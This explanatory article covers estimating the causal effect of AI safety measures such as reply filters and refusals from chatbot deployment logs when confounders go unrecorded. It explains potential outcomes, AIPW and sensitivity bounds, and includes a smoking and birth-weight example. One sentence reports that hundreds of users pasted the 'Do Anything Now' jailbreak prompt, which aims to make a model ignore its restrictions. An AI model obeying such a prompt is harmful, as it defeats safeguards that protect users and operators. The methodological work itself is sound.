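# Estimating the effect of AI safety measures from deployment logs when confounders are unmeasured

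## Deployment logs and the problem of hidden confounding

Companies that run AI chat services keep deployment logs, which are records of real conversations or sessions with a released system, along with whatever data the company chose to store about the user and the circumstances. The same companies keep changing their systems to make them less harmful, using safety measures such as a filter on the replies, a new policy on what to refuse, or a retrained model. The logs are the obvious place to check whether a measure worked, because they already exist and cover real use. When nobody assigned the change at random, epidemiologists and economists call this kind of analysis an observational study.

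Suppose a chat service adds an optional filter meant to stop dangerous replies. After a month, the logs show less harm in sessions with the filter on than in sessions with it off. The filter may have caused the difference. But the people who switched it on may have been unlikely to encounter harm anyway, and the two groups may have differed just as much if the filter had done nothing.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

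The best-known public log is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024), which released about a million conversations from people who agreed to have their chats collected in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Each record includes the text of both sides, the time, the model version, the user's country and state, some browser information, and a hashed IP address (a scrambled network address that lets an analyst link chats without learning who wrote them). A company's own logs usually add account data, such as settings or the age of the account. Outsiders can seldom check these logs because real conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

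Even basic fields can be missing or unreliable. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that the public release of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million chats, has no timestamps or user identifiers. WildChat's hashed addresses are only a rough proxy for individual users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which followed WildChat users over time, excluded 3,099 addresses, accounting for 677,000 conversations, because they probably belonged to shared networks. It still advises caution about any user-level result.

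Better record-keeping would fix some of that, but it would not supply the user's intent or state of mind, or what the user did after the conversation. For example, a novelist and a poisoner can type the same question about thallium. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem in studying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to estimate how often the assistant led people into false beliefs, or into judgments and actions at odds with their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, privacy restrictions limited the study to single chats, and users who regret following bad advice have no particular reason to come back and say so. The study therefore mostly rated the *potential* for such harm, and it describes its count of apparent real cases as a likely lower bound.

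### Bad responses, changed behaviour, harm in the world

"Harm fell" can mean that the system wrote fewer bad responses, that users behaved differently, or that fewer people came to harm. People often confuse these, and a log measures some of them much better than others.

Bad responses are the easiest to count because the logs contain the text and a classifier can grade it, though only roughly. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors over the user messages in WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of them and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the team read messages that only one detector had flagged, most turned out to be toxic, so either detector alone misses many toxic messages.

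Logs also record changes in users' behaviour, such as when a user sends another message, rephrases a refused request, or leaves. WildChat has no user ratings, so *Worth the Wait?* (2026), which looks at how reply speed affects people, could use it only to study whether they kept chatting. Leaving is hard to interpret, because a user who quits after a refusal may have dropped a dangerous plan or may have opened a different chatbot. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of on-screen warnings about chatbot risks, had logs only from the supported chatbots.

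Real-world harm, such as lost money, a broken relationship or an injury, mostly happens outside the log, and it can occur without any response that a classifier would flag. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can occur when nothing overtly unsafe appears on the screen. A filter could eliminate bad responses without reducing any of these harms. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a now widely used framework for evaluating AI systems. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the framework treats tests of a system's outputs in isolation as an early indicator of harm but not sufficient evidence of it.

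The outcome measures can even move in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. A developer that measured safety by approval would have counted those among its better conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the same research, approval fell below average where the text suggested that someone had actually acted against their own values. An analyst therefore has to say which outcome a safety measure was supposed to change before asking whether it worked.

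### Defining the effect

The standard definition of a causal effect compares two outcomes for the same unit, here a session. Let Y be 1 if harm occurs in the session (on whichever of the measures above the analyst has picked) and 0 if not. The session's potential outcomes are Y(1), the value Y would take with the filter on, and Y(0), the value it would take with the filter off. The effect of the filter on that session is Y(1) − Y(0). The log contains only one of the two outcomes, since nobody can observe Y(0) for a session that ran with the filter on, or Y(1) for one that ran with it off.

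Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean outcome if every session had the filter minus the mean outcome if none did. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with an invented table of twenty relatives of Zeus who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would kill six of them and save six others. A safety measure with an average effect near zero could likewise stop some dangerous replies while driving other users towards worse sources.

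A related quantity is the effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], which averages the filter's effect over only the sessions that had it (T = 1). It differs from the average causal effect whenever the filter helps some users more than others. Young and Dillon (2026) explain in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* that the average causal effect suits a decision about giving a feature to everyone, while the effect on the treated is more useful if future users will resemble the present ones. If only anxious parents have switched the filter on so far, its effect in their homes may be a poor guide to its effect in a general release.

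Both definitions assume that "filter on" means the same thing throughout the log, which is false if engineers retuned the filter halfway through the month. They also assume that one user's filter does not affect another user's outcome. This is less plausible for chat services, because users share tricks. Zhao and colleagues found 531 users pasting in versions of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, a text that circulates online and is meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Blocking it for half the users could easily change what the other half types.

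### Confounding

The difference in harm between filtered and unfiltered sessions equals the average causal effect only if the two groups were alike to begin with. A confounder is a feature that affects both the treatment a session gets and its outcome.

Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a well-known example from a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Overall, open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a small puncture procedure in 83%. But surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat, and 77% of patients with large stones had surgery, compared with 24% of those with small stones.

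The doctors had recorded the stones' sizes, so a later analyst could split the patients by stone size and see what had happened. A hidden confounder is one that was not recorded, so the analyst cannot split the data by it.

User caution is a plausible unmeasured confounder for the optional filter. Suppose half the users are cautious and 80% of them switch the filter on, while only 20% of the others do. Suppose also that harm occurs in 1% of cautious users' sessions and 5% of everyone else's, and that the filter has no effect. Then 80% of filtered sessions belong to cautious users, and the harm rate is 1.8% in the filtered group and 4.2% in the unfiltered group. The filter appears to have cut harm by more than half, and the log doesn't record the caution that explains the difference.

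The numbers are invented, but people who opt in to a feature do differ from those who don't. Young and Dillon studied a new Windows feature that users could choose to turn on, and found that the devices of those who did had been used more often and more intensively in the preceding weeks. Microsoft had recorded that earlier use, but a chat service with less detailed records would have had the same selection without being able to detect it.

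Prompts can also contain hidden confounders. Kireyev estimates how a refusal affects whether the user keeps chatting by comparing prompts that a model refused with very similar prompts that it answered. He judges similarity using each prompt's embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers that roughly encodes its meaning) and a score for how risky its content is. He warns that the model may react to some feature of style that the embedding leaves out. For example, curt, demanding wording might make a refusal more likely, and curt people might tend to leave early whatever answer they get. The estimated effect of the refusal would then include departures that would have happened anyway. The log records this wording in full, but it is still a hidden confounder because the analyst's variables do not capture it.

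Changes over time introduce further confounders. In WildChat, the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. They may well be right, but they mention in a footnote that they had suspended their GPT-4 service for budgetary reasons, so it had no traffic from July to October. The mix of models therefore changed within days of the update, and the mix of visitors may have changed too. An analyst can account for the change in models by looking only at GPT-3.5 conversations, but cannot use the log to identify the people who stopped coming. Sharma and colleagues were more cautious about a trend in Claude conversations that users submitted as feedback. The potential for harm in these conversations rose after May 2025, around the release of new models, but they declined to attribute the rise to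 any model, partly because the people sending feedback might have changed.

### Randomisation and overlap

Randomisation removes the problem at its root. If a coin flip decides which sessions get the filter, cautious users land in both groups in about equal proportion, and so do curt ones and everyone else, including types of user that nobody has thought of. What remains is chance imbalance, which shrinks as the sample grows. That is why *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which researchers randomly assigned people who had posted toxic comments either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group, can treat the differences in later behaviour as causal. (There were no statistically significant ones.)

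Without random assignment, the analyst has to assume that, among sessions with the same recorded variables, which ones got the filter is unrelated to their potential outcomes. This assumption is usually called unconfoundedness, and no test on the log can confirm it.

The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of session has some chance of getting the measure and some chance of not getting it. If the service forces the filter on for all minors' accounts, the log contains no unfiltered sessions from minors for comparison, and any estimate for that group is extrapolation. An update that reaches every user on the same day causes the same problem, because no later conversation runs on the old system. Unlike unconfoundedness, overlap is checkable, at least for the recorded variables.

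### The usual estimator

Given those two assumptions, most recent work of this kind uses augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW, which Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced in 1994. Let X stand for the recorded variables of a session. The analyst first fits two kinds of model to the log. The outcome models μ̂₁(X) and μ̂₀(X) predict the rate of harm with and without the filter. The propensity model ê(X) predicts the probability that a session with those variables has the filter on. Each session then gets a score, and the estimate is the average score over the whole log. The score is

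$$\left[\hat{\mu}_1(X)+\frac{T}{\hat{e}(X)}\,\bigl(Y-\hat{\mu}_1(X)\bigr)\right]-\left[\hat{\mu}_0(X)+\frac{1-T}{1-\hat{e}(X)}\,\bigl(Y-\hat{\mu}_0(X)\bigr)\right]$$

The first outcome prediction minus the second is the predicted effect. The terms with fractions correct it, using the amount by which each prediction missed. Suppose sessions of one type have the filter on one time in five, with predicted harm of 2% with the filter and 5% without, so the predicted effect is −3 percentage points. If the filtered sessions of this type actually show harm 4% of the time, the outcome model is off by 2 points. Dividing by ê = 0.2 makes each filtered session count as five sessions of its type, so the miss counts at full weight and the estimate for this type correctly moves from −3 to −1. Overlap matters in practice because the formula gives a handful of sessions very large weights where ê is close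 to 0 or 1.

Young and Dillon call the method doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome models or the propensity model is correct. The adjustment can be large. For one chatbot in Kireyev's data, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. AIPW reduced the gap to about 3 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Most of the raw difference came from the prompts, since chatbots refuse risky prompts more often and the people who send them tend to leave sooner anyway.

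But every piece of the formula is a function of X, so AIPW corrects only for recorded variables, and double robustness protects only against modelling those variables badly. Moosavi, Gorbach and de Luna (2024), in *Valid causal inference with unobserved confounding in high-dimensional settings*, show that when a confounder is missing from X, the estimate converges to a value that differs from the true effect by the confounding bias. If the log doesn't record the caution of the users described above, AIPW would converge to a reduction of 2.4 percentage points for a filter that does nothing, even if both models were perfect. A hundred times as many sessions would only narrow the spread of estimates around 2.4. The uncertainty from unmeasured confounding does not decrease with sample size, as Genbäck and de Luna (2017) note in *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding*, so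 an interval that allows for it keeps a minimum width however long the log grows.

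## Why more data does not narrow the interval: a filter example

In an invented example, a chat service keeps a month of logs, and an optional filter was on in half of the conversations. Harmful responses occur in 2% of the filtered conversations and 3% of the rest. The logs contain no other information about the users, so the estimated effect of the filter is the difference between the two rates, −1 percentage point.

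The estimate can be wrong for two separate reasons. Let D̂ be the estimate, D the value it would settle at with unlimited conversations of the same kind, and τ the average causal effect. Then

$$\hat D-\tau=(\hat D-D)+(D-\tau)$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which depends on which conversations happened to take place that month. With n conversations, its typical size is the standard error

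$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{n/2}+\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{n/2}}$$

This is about 0.31 points for 10,000 conversations and a tenth of that for a million. The formula treats conversations as independent, but heavy users contribute many similar ones, so a real log would have a larger standard error. The second bracket is the confounding bias, b, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

### Building the interval

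An analyst who knew b would subtract it from the estimate and report D̂ − b ± 1.96 SE, the usual 95% confidence interval moved sideways. Nobody knows b, but the analyst may be willing to assume that it lies between two limits, b_min and b_max. These limits are sensitivity parameters, meaning numbers that the analyst supplies because the data cannot. The analyst then works out the shifted interval for every b within the limits and keeps every value that at least one of them contains. The result runs

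$$\text{from}\quad \hat D-b_{max}-1.96\,SE\quad\text{to}\quad \hat D-b_{min}+1.96\,SE$$

Genbäck and de Luna construct their uncertainty intervals this way, although they derive b from an assumed correlation instead of limiting it directly. Together, the shifted intervals contain the true effect at least 95% of the time, because one of them uses the true b and that interval alone contains the effect 95% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds if the true b lies outside the limits.

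The interval's width is (b_max − b_min) + 3.92 SE, and only the second term shrinks with more data. If the analyst allows b to be anything from −1.5 to +1.5 points, the first term stays at 3 points.

| Conversations | 95% confidence interval (points) | Uncertainty interval (points) | Width of uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −3.1 to 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 million | −1.06 to −0.94 | −2.6 to 0.6 | 3.1 |
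| 100 million | −1.006 to −0.994 | −2.5 to 0.5 | 3.0 |

With unlimited data, the uncertainty interval would shrink to the ignorance interval, which runs from −2.5 to +0.5 and has width b_max − b_min. At a million conversations, it is already within 0.12 points of that minimum width. In every row, the confidence interval excludes zero but the uncertainty interval includes it. However long the log, a developer using the confidence interval would conclude that the filter has been shown to work, and one using the uncertainty interval would conclude that it has not.

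Election polls let us see this in real data because the vote later reveals the right answer. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The bias there came from who answered the survey, not from who received a treatment, but the arithmetic is similar. Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part. In the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, the estimate of Trump's vote missed by more than ten standard errors, while in Vermont and Wyoming it stayed within the usual margin. The small states' polls were no better, but their margins were wide enough to cover the error. Chooi calculates that the 4,035 Californians gave about as much information as 13 people drawn at random, and the 88 people in Wyoming about as much as 17. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng uses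 the term "big data paradox" for this pattern, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

Those figures describe the sample before the pollsters weighted it using the election result, which removed most of the error. Chooi also tried a correction that would have been available before the vote, using the size of the bias in the 2016 election. This reduced the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both years, and it used information from outside the 2024 poll.

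### What a bias of 1.5 points would take

A limit on b means little until it describes some kind of user. Arah (2026), in *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters*, gives a formula that does this for the effect on the treated. For a hidden trait that people either have or lack, the bias is a product:

b = (extra harm among people with the trait, when unfiltered) × (share with the trait in the filtered group − share in the unfiltered group)

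Suppose that without the filter, 5% of reckless users' conversations turn harmful, against 1% of everyone else's, a difference of 4 percentage points. A bias of −1.5 points then requires the share of reckless users to be 37.5 points lower in the filtered group than in the unfiltered group, for example 12.5% against 50%. That gap is large but not absurd. The example in the previous section had the same 4-point difference in harm, but the share of cautious users differed by 60 points between the groups, which gave a bias of −2.4 points. An analyst who assumed that the bias for that service was within ±1.5 points would have been wrong.

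For several types of user, the formula becomes a sum with one product for each type. Arah warns against using only the largest product. In one of his examples, two of three types are more common in the treated group, one by 10 points and the other by 5. If the effect of the trait on the outcome is completely unknown, the bias can reach 15 points, but an analyst who looked only at the larger of these gaps would put the limit at 10. Arah adds that it is easy to cheat by picking the narrowest available bound when it preserves one's result.

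For the average causal effect, b combines two gaps of this sort. One is the difference between the groups in how much harm they would have had with no filter, and the other is the difference in how much they would have had with it:

$$b=P(T{=}1)\bigl(E[Y(0)|T{=}1]-E[Y(0)|T{=}0]\bigr)+P(T{=}0)\bigl(E[Y(1)|T{=}1]-E[Y(1)|T{=}0]\bigr)$$

When the filter has the same effect on everybody, the two gaps are equal and Arah's formula gives the answer for both kinds of effect. Statisticians call this difference in potential outcomes the confounding function, and it defines one of the families of methods listed in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026). Other families limit how far a hidden factor could shift the odds of treatment, or how far an estimator's weights could be from the correct ones.

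### Three populations with the same log

The table describes three invented populations in which no analysis of the log could determine b, however long the log. In each population, half of the conversations have the filter. Each pair of figures gives the filtered value first, then the unfiltered one.

| | Filter does nothing | Filter works | Filter backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless users' share of conversations | 25% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 12.5% / 50% |
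| Harm rate among reckless users | 5% / 5% | 3% / 5% | 5.5% / 5% |
| Harm rate among other users | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1.5% / 1% |
| Harm rate in the log | 2% / 3% | 2% / 3% | 2% / 3% |
| True average effect (points) | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Confounding bias (points) | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |

The log doesn't record who is reckless. It contains four kinds of conversation, and their shares are identical in all three populations: 1% filtered and harmful, 49% filtered and harmless, 1.5% unfiltered and harmful, and 48.5% unfiltered and harmless. Any statistic or machine-learning model that an analyst computes from the log will therefore behave the same way in all three. For example, a test that flags a useless filter 90% of the time would flag a working one just as often.

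Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, define an effect as not identifiable when two causal accounts fit the same observed data but imply different effects. Recording more variables doesn't rule this out, because the same construction works among conversations with identical recorded values, as long as they still differ in some hidden way. Random assignment would rule out the first and third columns, where reckless users are unevenly spread. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that identification problems are often a bigger obstacle to research than statistical imprecision.

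### Bounds that assume almost nothing

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how wide the interval would be if the analyst assumed no limit on b, using only the fact that the outcome has a smallest and a largest possible value. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation for a yes/no outcome, and applying it to the filter takes only a few lines.

Half of the conversations had the filter, and their harm rate was 2%. The other half did not, so their harm rate under the filter is unknown and could be from 0% to 100%. If every conversation had the filter, the overall harm rate would therefore be between 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0% = 1% and 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 100% = 51%. By the same reasoning, the harm rate if no conversation had the filter would be between 1.5% and 51.5%. The effect is the rate with the filter minus the rate without it, so it lies between 1 − 51.5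 = −50.5 points and 51 − 1.5 = +49.5 points.

The interval is 100 points wide, and it would have been that wide whatever the log contained. The unknown rate in each group, filtered and unfiltered, adds a width equal to that group's share of the conversations, and the two shares add up to 100%. The interval also always includes zero, so for a yes/no outcome these worst-case bounds can never show that a measure did more good than harm. They are still half the width of the range that was possible before seeing any data, which ran from −100 to +100 points.

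These bounds are useless in practice for rare harms. The effect could be +49.5 points only if every unfiltered conversation would have turned harmful under the filter and no filtered conversation would have been harmful without it. A developer arguing over a harm rate of 2% or 3% gains nothing from learning that the filter might cause harm in half of all conversations. If the rates were 0.02% and 0.03%, the interval would still be 100 points wide. If the outcome has no largest value, as with money lost to a scam, there are no bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran tried the same idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave it up because the results were often very conservative.

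Polling shows how conservative a worst-case interval can be. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes that pollsters report a margin that covers both sampling error and the worst possible bias from people who don't respond. The bias part depends only on the share of people who didn't respond. Chooi cites one poll that reported a margin of about 3% but had a total margin of about 49%.

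Extra assumptions narrow the bounds, and Molinari recommends in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) that researchers report how much each one contributes. If the developer assumes that the filter never causes harm in a conversation that would otherwise have been harmless, the interval becomes −50.5 to 0. If the developer instead assumes that neither group's harm rate would exceed 6%, with or without the filter, 6% replaces 100% in the calculation and the interval becomes −3.5 to +2.5. Making both assumptions gives −3.5 to 0. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the 6% ceiling, which the developer could defend by citing the harm rates of other services. The first assumption is less plausible than it looks, because a user whose request is blocked may rephrase it and get something worse.

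### How large a bias would cancel the finding

An analyst can also ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain the result away. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, recommend a method that requires only the published confidence interval and revives an approach James Robins and colleagues developed around 1999. The reader takes the end of the interval nearest to zero. Hidden factors would have to produce at least that large a difference between the groups, even if neither were treated, before the evidence for an effect disappeared.

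For the filter, the end of the interval nearest zero is −0.39 points with 10,000 conversations, −0.94 with a million and −0.99 with 100 million. A longer log therefore makes the finding harder to overturn here, but the bias needed to overturn it never exceeds 1 point, the size of the estimate itself. The bias is that large in the "filter does nothing" population, where reckless users make up a quarter of one group and half of the other.

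Zhang and Small chose their cases to show that whether a tipping point is reassuring depends on the study. A 1987 study found that pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of a low-birthweight baby, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2. Hidden differences that raised the risk by a factor of just 1.1 would have been enough to make the interval include no effect, and a later trial that switched some coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight. Another 1987 study examined whether losing a spouse or child in a car crash still caused depression four to seven years later. Of the bereaved, 31% reported persistent low mood, against 10% of similar people, and the interval for the difference ran from 6 to 41 points. Even a hidden difference as small as 6 points is hard to imagine here, because the researchers counted only crashes for which the driver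 was not responsible, and such crashes happen to people more or less at random.

The classic success is showing that smoking causes lung cancer. In a large study begun in 1959, smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of matched non-smokers, with a lower limit of five. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that, to explain a ninefold difference, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Geneticists later found variants that affect both, but with an odds ratio for cancer of only about 1.7.

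The vitamin C case shows how the method can mislead. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The treated patients lived about 160 days longer, with an interval from 100 to 220 days. Randomised trials found no benefit, although Pauling was convinced and a hidden difference that adds 100 days of life sounds implausible for people in that condition. The comparison had left out the stage of the disease, and doctors appeared to have classed the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier in their illness. How reassuring a tipping point is depends on what the study recorded, and a log with no information about users' intentions is more like Pauling's study than the one on car crashes.

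Zhang and Small also suggest benchmarking, which means judging a hidden confounder by the strength of a recorded one. In a study of sisters, those who had lost a sibling got 0.52 fewer years of education, but the study did not record whether the dead sibling had been disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than that, it could not explain the whole difference. By Arah's formula, the bias cannot exceed the effect of the trait, because two groups can differ in the share of people with the trait by at most 100 percentage points. Once Zhang and Small allowed for sampling error in both numbers, the comparison was inconclusive.

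### Limiting the number of hidden types

Jun and Zincenko (2026) identify a different limit in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*. They suppose that the hidden confounder divides people into a finite number of types, and that within each type, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In their basic model, each type's outcomes also follow a bell curve, so the outcomes of the treated and untreated groups are each a blend of bell curves. With enough data, an analyst can recover the number of curves in each blend, their centres and their weights, but cannot tell which treated curve and which untreated curve belong to the same type.

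Suppose each group shows two curves, a low one and a high one. If there are only two types of people, the curves can be matched in two ways: low with low and high with high, or low with high and high with low. Each matching implies a single value for the effect. But there may be three or four types, because two types can share a curve in one group and have different curves in the other. In general, if the groups show G(0) and G(1) curves, the number of types can be anything from the larger of these numbers to their product. Jun and Zincenko prove that there is a cutoff at G(0) + G(1) − 1 types. At or above it, the bounds are essentially a version of Manski's, with the lowest and highest curve centres in place of the smallest and largest possible outcomes.

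With two curves in each group the cutoff is three, so a small increase in the number of types is enough to lose everything the method gained. Jun and Zincenko try it on well-known data from an American job-training programme, with the logarithm of earnings as the outcome. If there are two types of people, the training raised log earnings by either 0.28 or 0.56. If there are three or four, the effect is somewhere between −0.75 and 1.59. The data come from a randomised trial, though, and an ordinary regression on them gives an effect of about 0.07, which is not clearly different from zero. Leaving out people with no earnings may have unbalanced the groups, but the two-type estimates are still surprisingly far from 0.07. They may result more from fitting bell curves to 308 people than from any real division into types.

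The filter log could not support this analysis anyway. A harm rate of 2% might mean that every conversation had a 2% risk, or that half had a 4% risk and half had none, and a single yes or no per conversation looks the same in both cases. Several observations of each user would help. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) proves that, with enough of them, blends of yes/no outcomes are identifiable except in special cases, and Sood and Shah describe how to estimate such blends. For the simplest method, one part of the error shrinks with the number of users and another shrinks only with the number of observations per user, so adding millions of users with one conversation each would not reduce the second part. Rare harms make this worse, because a user whose conversations each carry a 5% risk still has a 60% chance of having ten without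 harm, and would then look the same as a safe user.

### The objection that the limit is arbitrary

The analyst chose the limits of ±1.5, and nobody can check them. With limits of ±0.9, the ignorance interval would have run from −1.9 to −0.1, and the developer could have announced that the filter works. With limits of ±1.1, the interval would have included zero. Because such a small change in the assumption changes the conclusion, the interval may seem arbitrary.

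The usual reply is that a confidence interval makes the same kind of assumption. Setting b_min = b_max = 0 in the formula gives the ordinary interval, so anyone who reports that interval as a range for the causal effect has assumed that hidden confounding is exactly zero. That assumption is stronger than ±1.5 and often less believable. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) simulated data with a hidden confounder and computed 95% intervals that assumed there was none. In some settings, these intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for the wider habit of making exact predictions from assumptions nobody can defend. He blames incentives, since journals reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

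The reply is right about confidence intervals, but it doesn't justify the number 1.5. An analyst at least can't adjust zero to get a preferred result. A limit on b needs its own justification, and researchers disagree about what kind. Jun and Zincenko attribute to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum the view that a sensitivity parameter doesn't always need an interpretation, because all that matters is that the baseline assumption may be false for some reason. They disagree, arguing that nobody can judge whether a departure from that assumption is plausible without knowing what it would consist of. Their position seems better for a safety measure. A safety team can debate whether reckless users are 25 points rarer among people who turn on a filter, and might even run a survey to find out, but it would find it much harder to debate the number 1.5 without an interpretation.

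Fixing the limits before seeing the estimate would also prevent the switch from 1.1 to 0.9, and publishing the tipping point lets readers apply their own limits. Sometimes the analyst knows at least the direction of the bias. If people who choose the filter are almost certainly more careful than those who don't, b cannot be positive, and limits of −1.5 and 0 give an ignorance interval from −1 to +0.5, half the previous width. But this only rules out the possibility that the filter works better than it appears to. The upper end stays at +0.5, so the developer still cannot tell whether the filter reduces harm.

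## Smoking and birth weight: building an uncertainty interval

In the filter example, the analyst assumed the limits on hidden confounding. Moosavi and colleagues took theirs from clinical knowledge when they studied the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight. Their ordinary confidence interval for the effect runs from −273 to −168 grams. Allowing for hidden differences between smokers and non-smokers widened it to between −333 and 49 grams.

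### From missing blood tests to missing outcomes

Uncertainty intervals began as a way of handling missing data. *Ignorance and uncertainty regions as inferential tools in a sensitivity analysis* (Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2006) illustrates them with a 1996 survey of HIV among pregnant women near Nairobi. Of 787 blood samples, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 gave no result. Leaving out the 36 gives an infection rate of 6.9%, but the women without results may have differed from the rest. The rate among all 787 would be 6.6% if none of the 36 had HIV and 11.2% if all of them did, and the other 751 results cannot show where in that range the true rate lies. An analyst who assumes that at most a quarter of the 36 were positive can narrow the range to between 6.6% and 7.8%.

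Vansteelandt and colleagues call such a range an ignorance region, and they widen it to allow for sampling error. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) had already used both ideas on data from a Slovenian plebiscite about independence. The plebiscite data showed that comparing the answers from a standard model and one alternative, as analysts often did at the time, can mislead.

When the ignorance region is wide, Vansteelandt and colleagues show that a sampling-error margin of 1.645 standard errors at each end is enough for 95% coverage, instead of the usual 1.96. A true value near one end of the region is far from the other, so in practice the interval can miss it only at the near end. The union of ordinary 95% intervals, as in the filter example, is therefore slightly too wide, though the difference is trivial with a long log.

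Causal effects fit the same framework because each person has two potential outcomes and one of them is always missing. Under 5% of the test results were missing in the Kenyan survey, whereas half of the potential outcomes are missing in any comparison of smokers and non-smokers. Genbäck and de Luna use one sensitivity parameter for the outcomes that untreated people would have had under treatment and another for the outcomes that treated people would have had without it. An analyst who wants only the effect on the treated needs just the second parameter.

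### The births

The sample contains 4,996 of the roughly 500,000 single births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. *Semiparametric Sensitivity Analysis* (Scharfstein, Nabi and colleagues, 2021) analysed it first and describes it in more detail. Babies born to the 942 mothers who smoked weighed 3,133 grams on average, and those born to the 4,054 mothers who did not smoke weighed 3,412 grams. The difference between the unrounded averages is 278 grams.

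Smokers also differed from non-smokers in their recorded characteristics. About 33% had not finished high school, compared with 15% of non-smokers, and 9.6% drank alcohol, compared with 1.9%. Moosavi and colleagues started with nine recorded characteristics, including age, education, marital status and the number of prenatal visits. They expanded these into 80 terms by adding powers and combinations, and used an algorithm to select the useful ones. The AIPW estimate of smoking's effect was then −221 grams, so the recorded differences accounted for about a fifth of the raw gap.

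The records contain no information on the mothers' diet, genes or use of drugs other than alcohol, and very little on their social circumstances. Any of these might affect both smoking and birth weight.

### Correlated leftovers

Moosavi and colleagues describe hidden confounding with a model of how women come to smoke. Each woman has an inclination to smoke, T\*, and smokes if it is above zero. Part of the inclination follows from her recorded characteristics X, and the rest does not. The same goes for the weight her baby would have if she smoked:

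$$T^*=g(X)+\eta,\qquad Y(1)=E[Y(1)\mid X]+\xi$$

Here g(X) is the predictable part of the inclination, and η is the leftover part, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The leftover part of the birth weight is ξ, with standard deviation σ. The sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between η and ξ, and it is zero if the records contain every confounder. It is negative if women with poor diets are more likely to smoke than we would predict from their records, and would have lighter babies than predicted whether or not they smoked.

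The model also assumes that the two leftovers are related by a straight line, so that a woman whose η is one unit higher has an expected ξ that is ρσ grams higher. The bias then follows in a few steps. A woman smokes only if η is greater than −g(X), so smokers have a higher average η than the population they come from. For a bell curve, that average is

$$\lambda(g)=\frac{\phi(g)}{\Phi(g)}$$

where φ(g) is the height of the standard bell curve at g, and Φ(g) is the area under it to the left of g, which is also the woman's predicted chance of smoking. Among smokers with characteristics X, the leftover birth weight therefore averages ρσλ(g(X)) instead of zero. The AIPW estimator learns what babies weigh under smoking from the smokers and applies it to everyone, so its error is this quantity averaged over all the women:

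$$b=\rho\,\sigma\,E[\lambda(g(X))]$$

The factor λ measures how unusual the treated people are. It is about 0.11 for a woman with a 95% predicted chance of smoking, 0.80 for one with a 50% chance and 1.43 for one with a 19% chance, the share of smokers in the sample. When few women of a certain kind smoke, the ones who do must have had a strong unrecorded inclination to smoke, so they are a poor guide to the others.

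That is the bias in the average weight if all women smoked. The average if none did has its own correlation ρ₀ and its own spread σ₀, and Genbäck and de Luna show that the two biases add up:

$$b=\rho_1\sigma_1E[\lambda(g(X))]+\rho_0\sigma_0E[\lambda(-g(X))]$$

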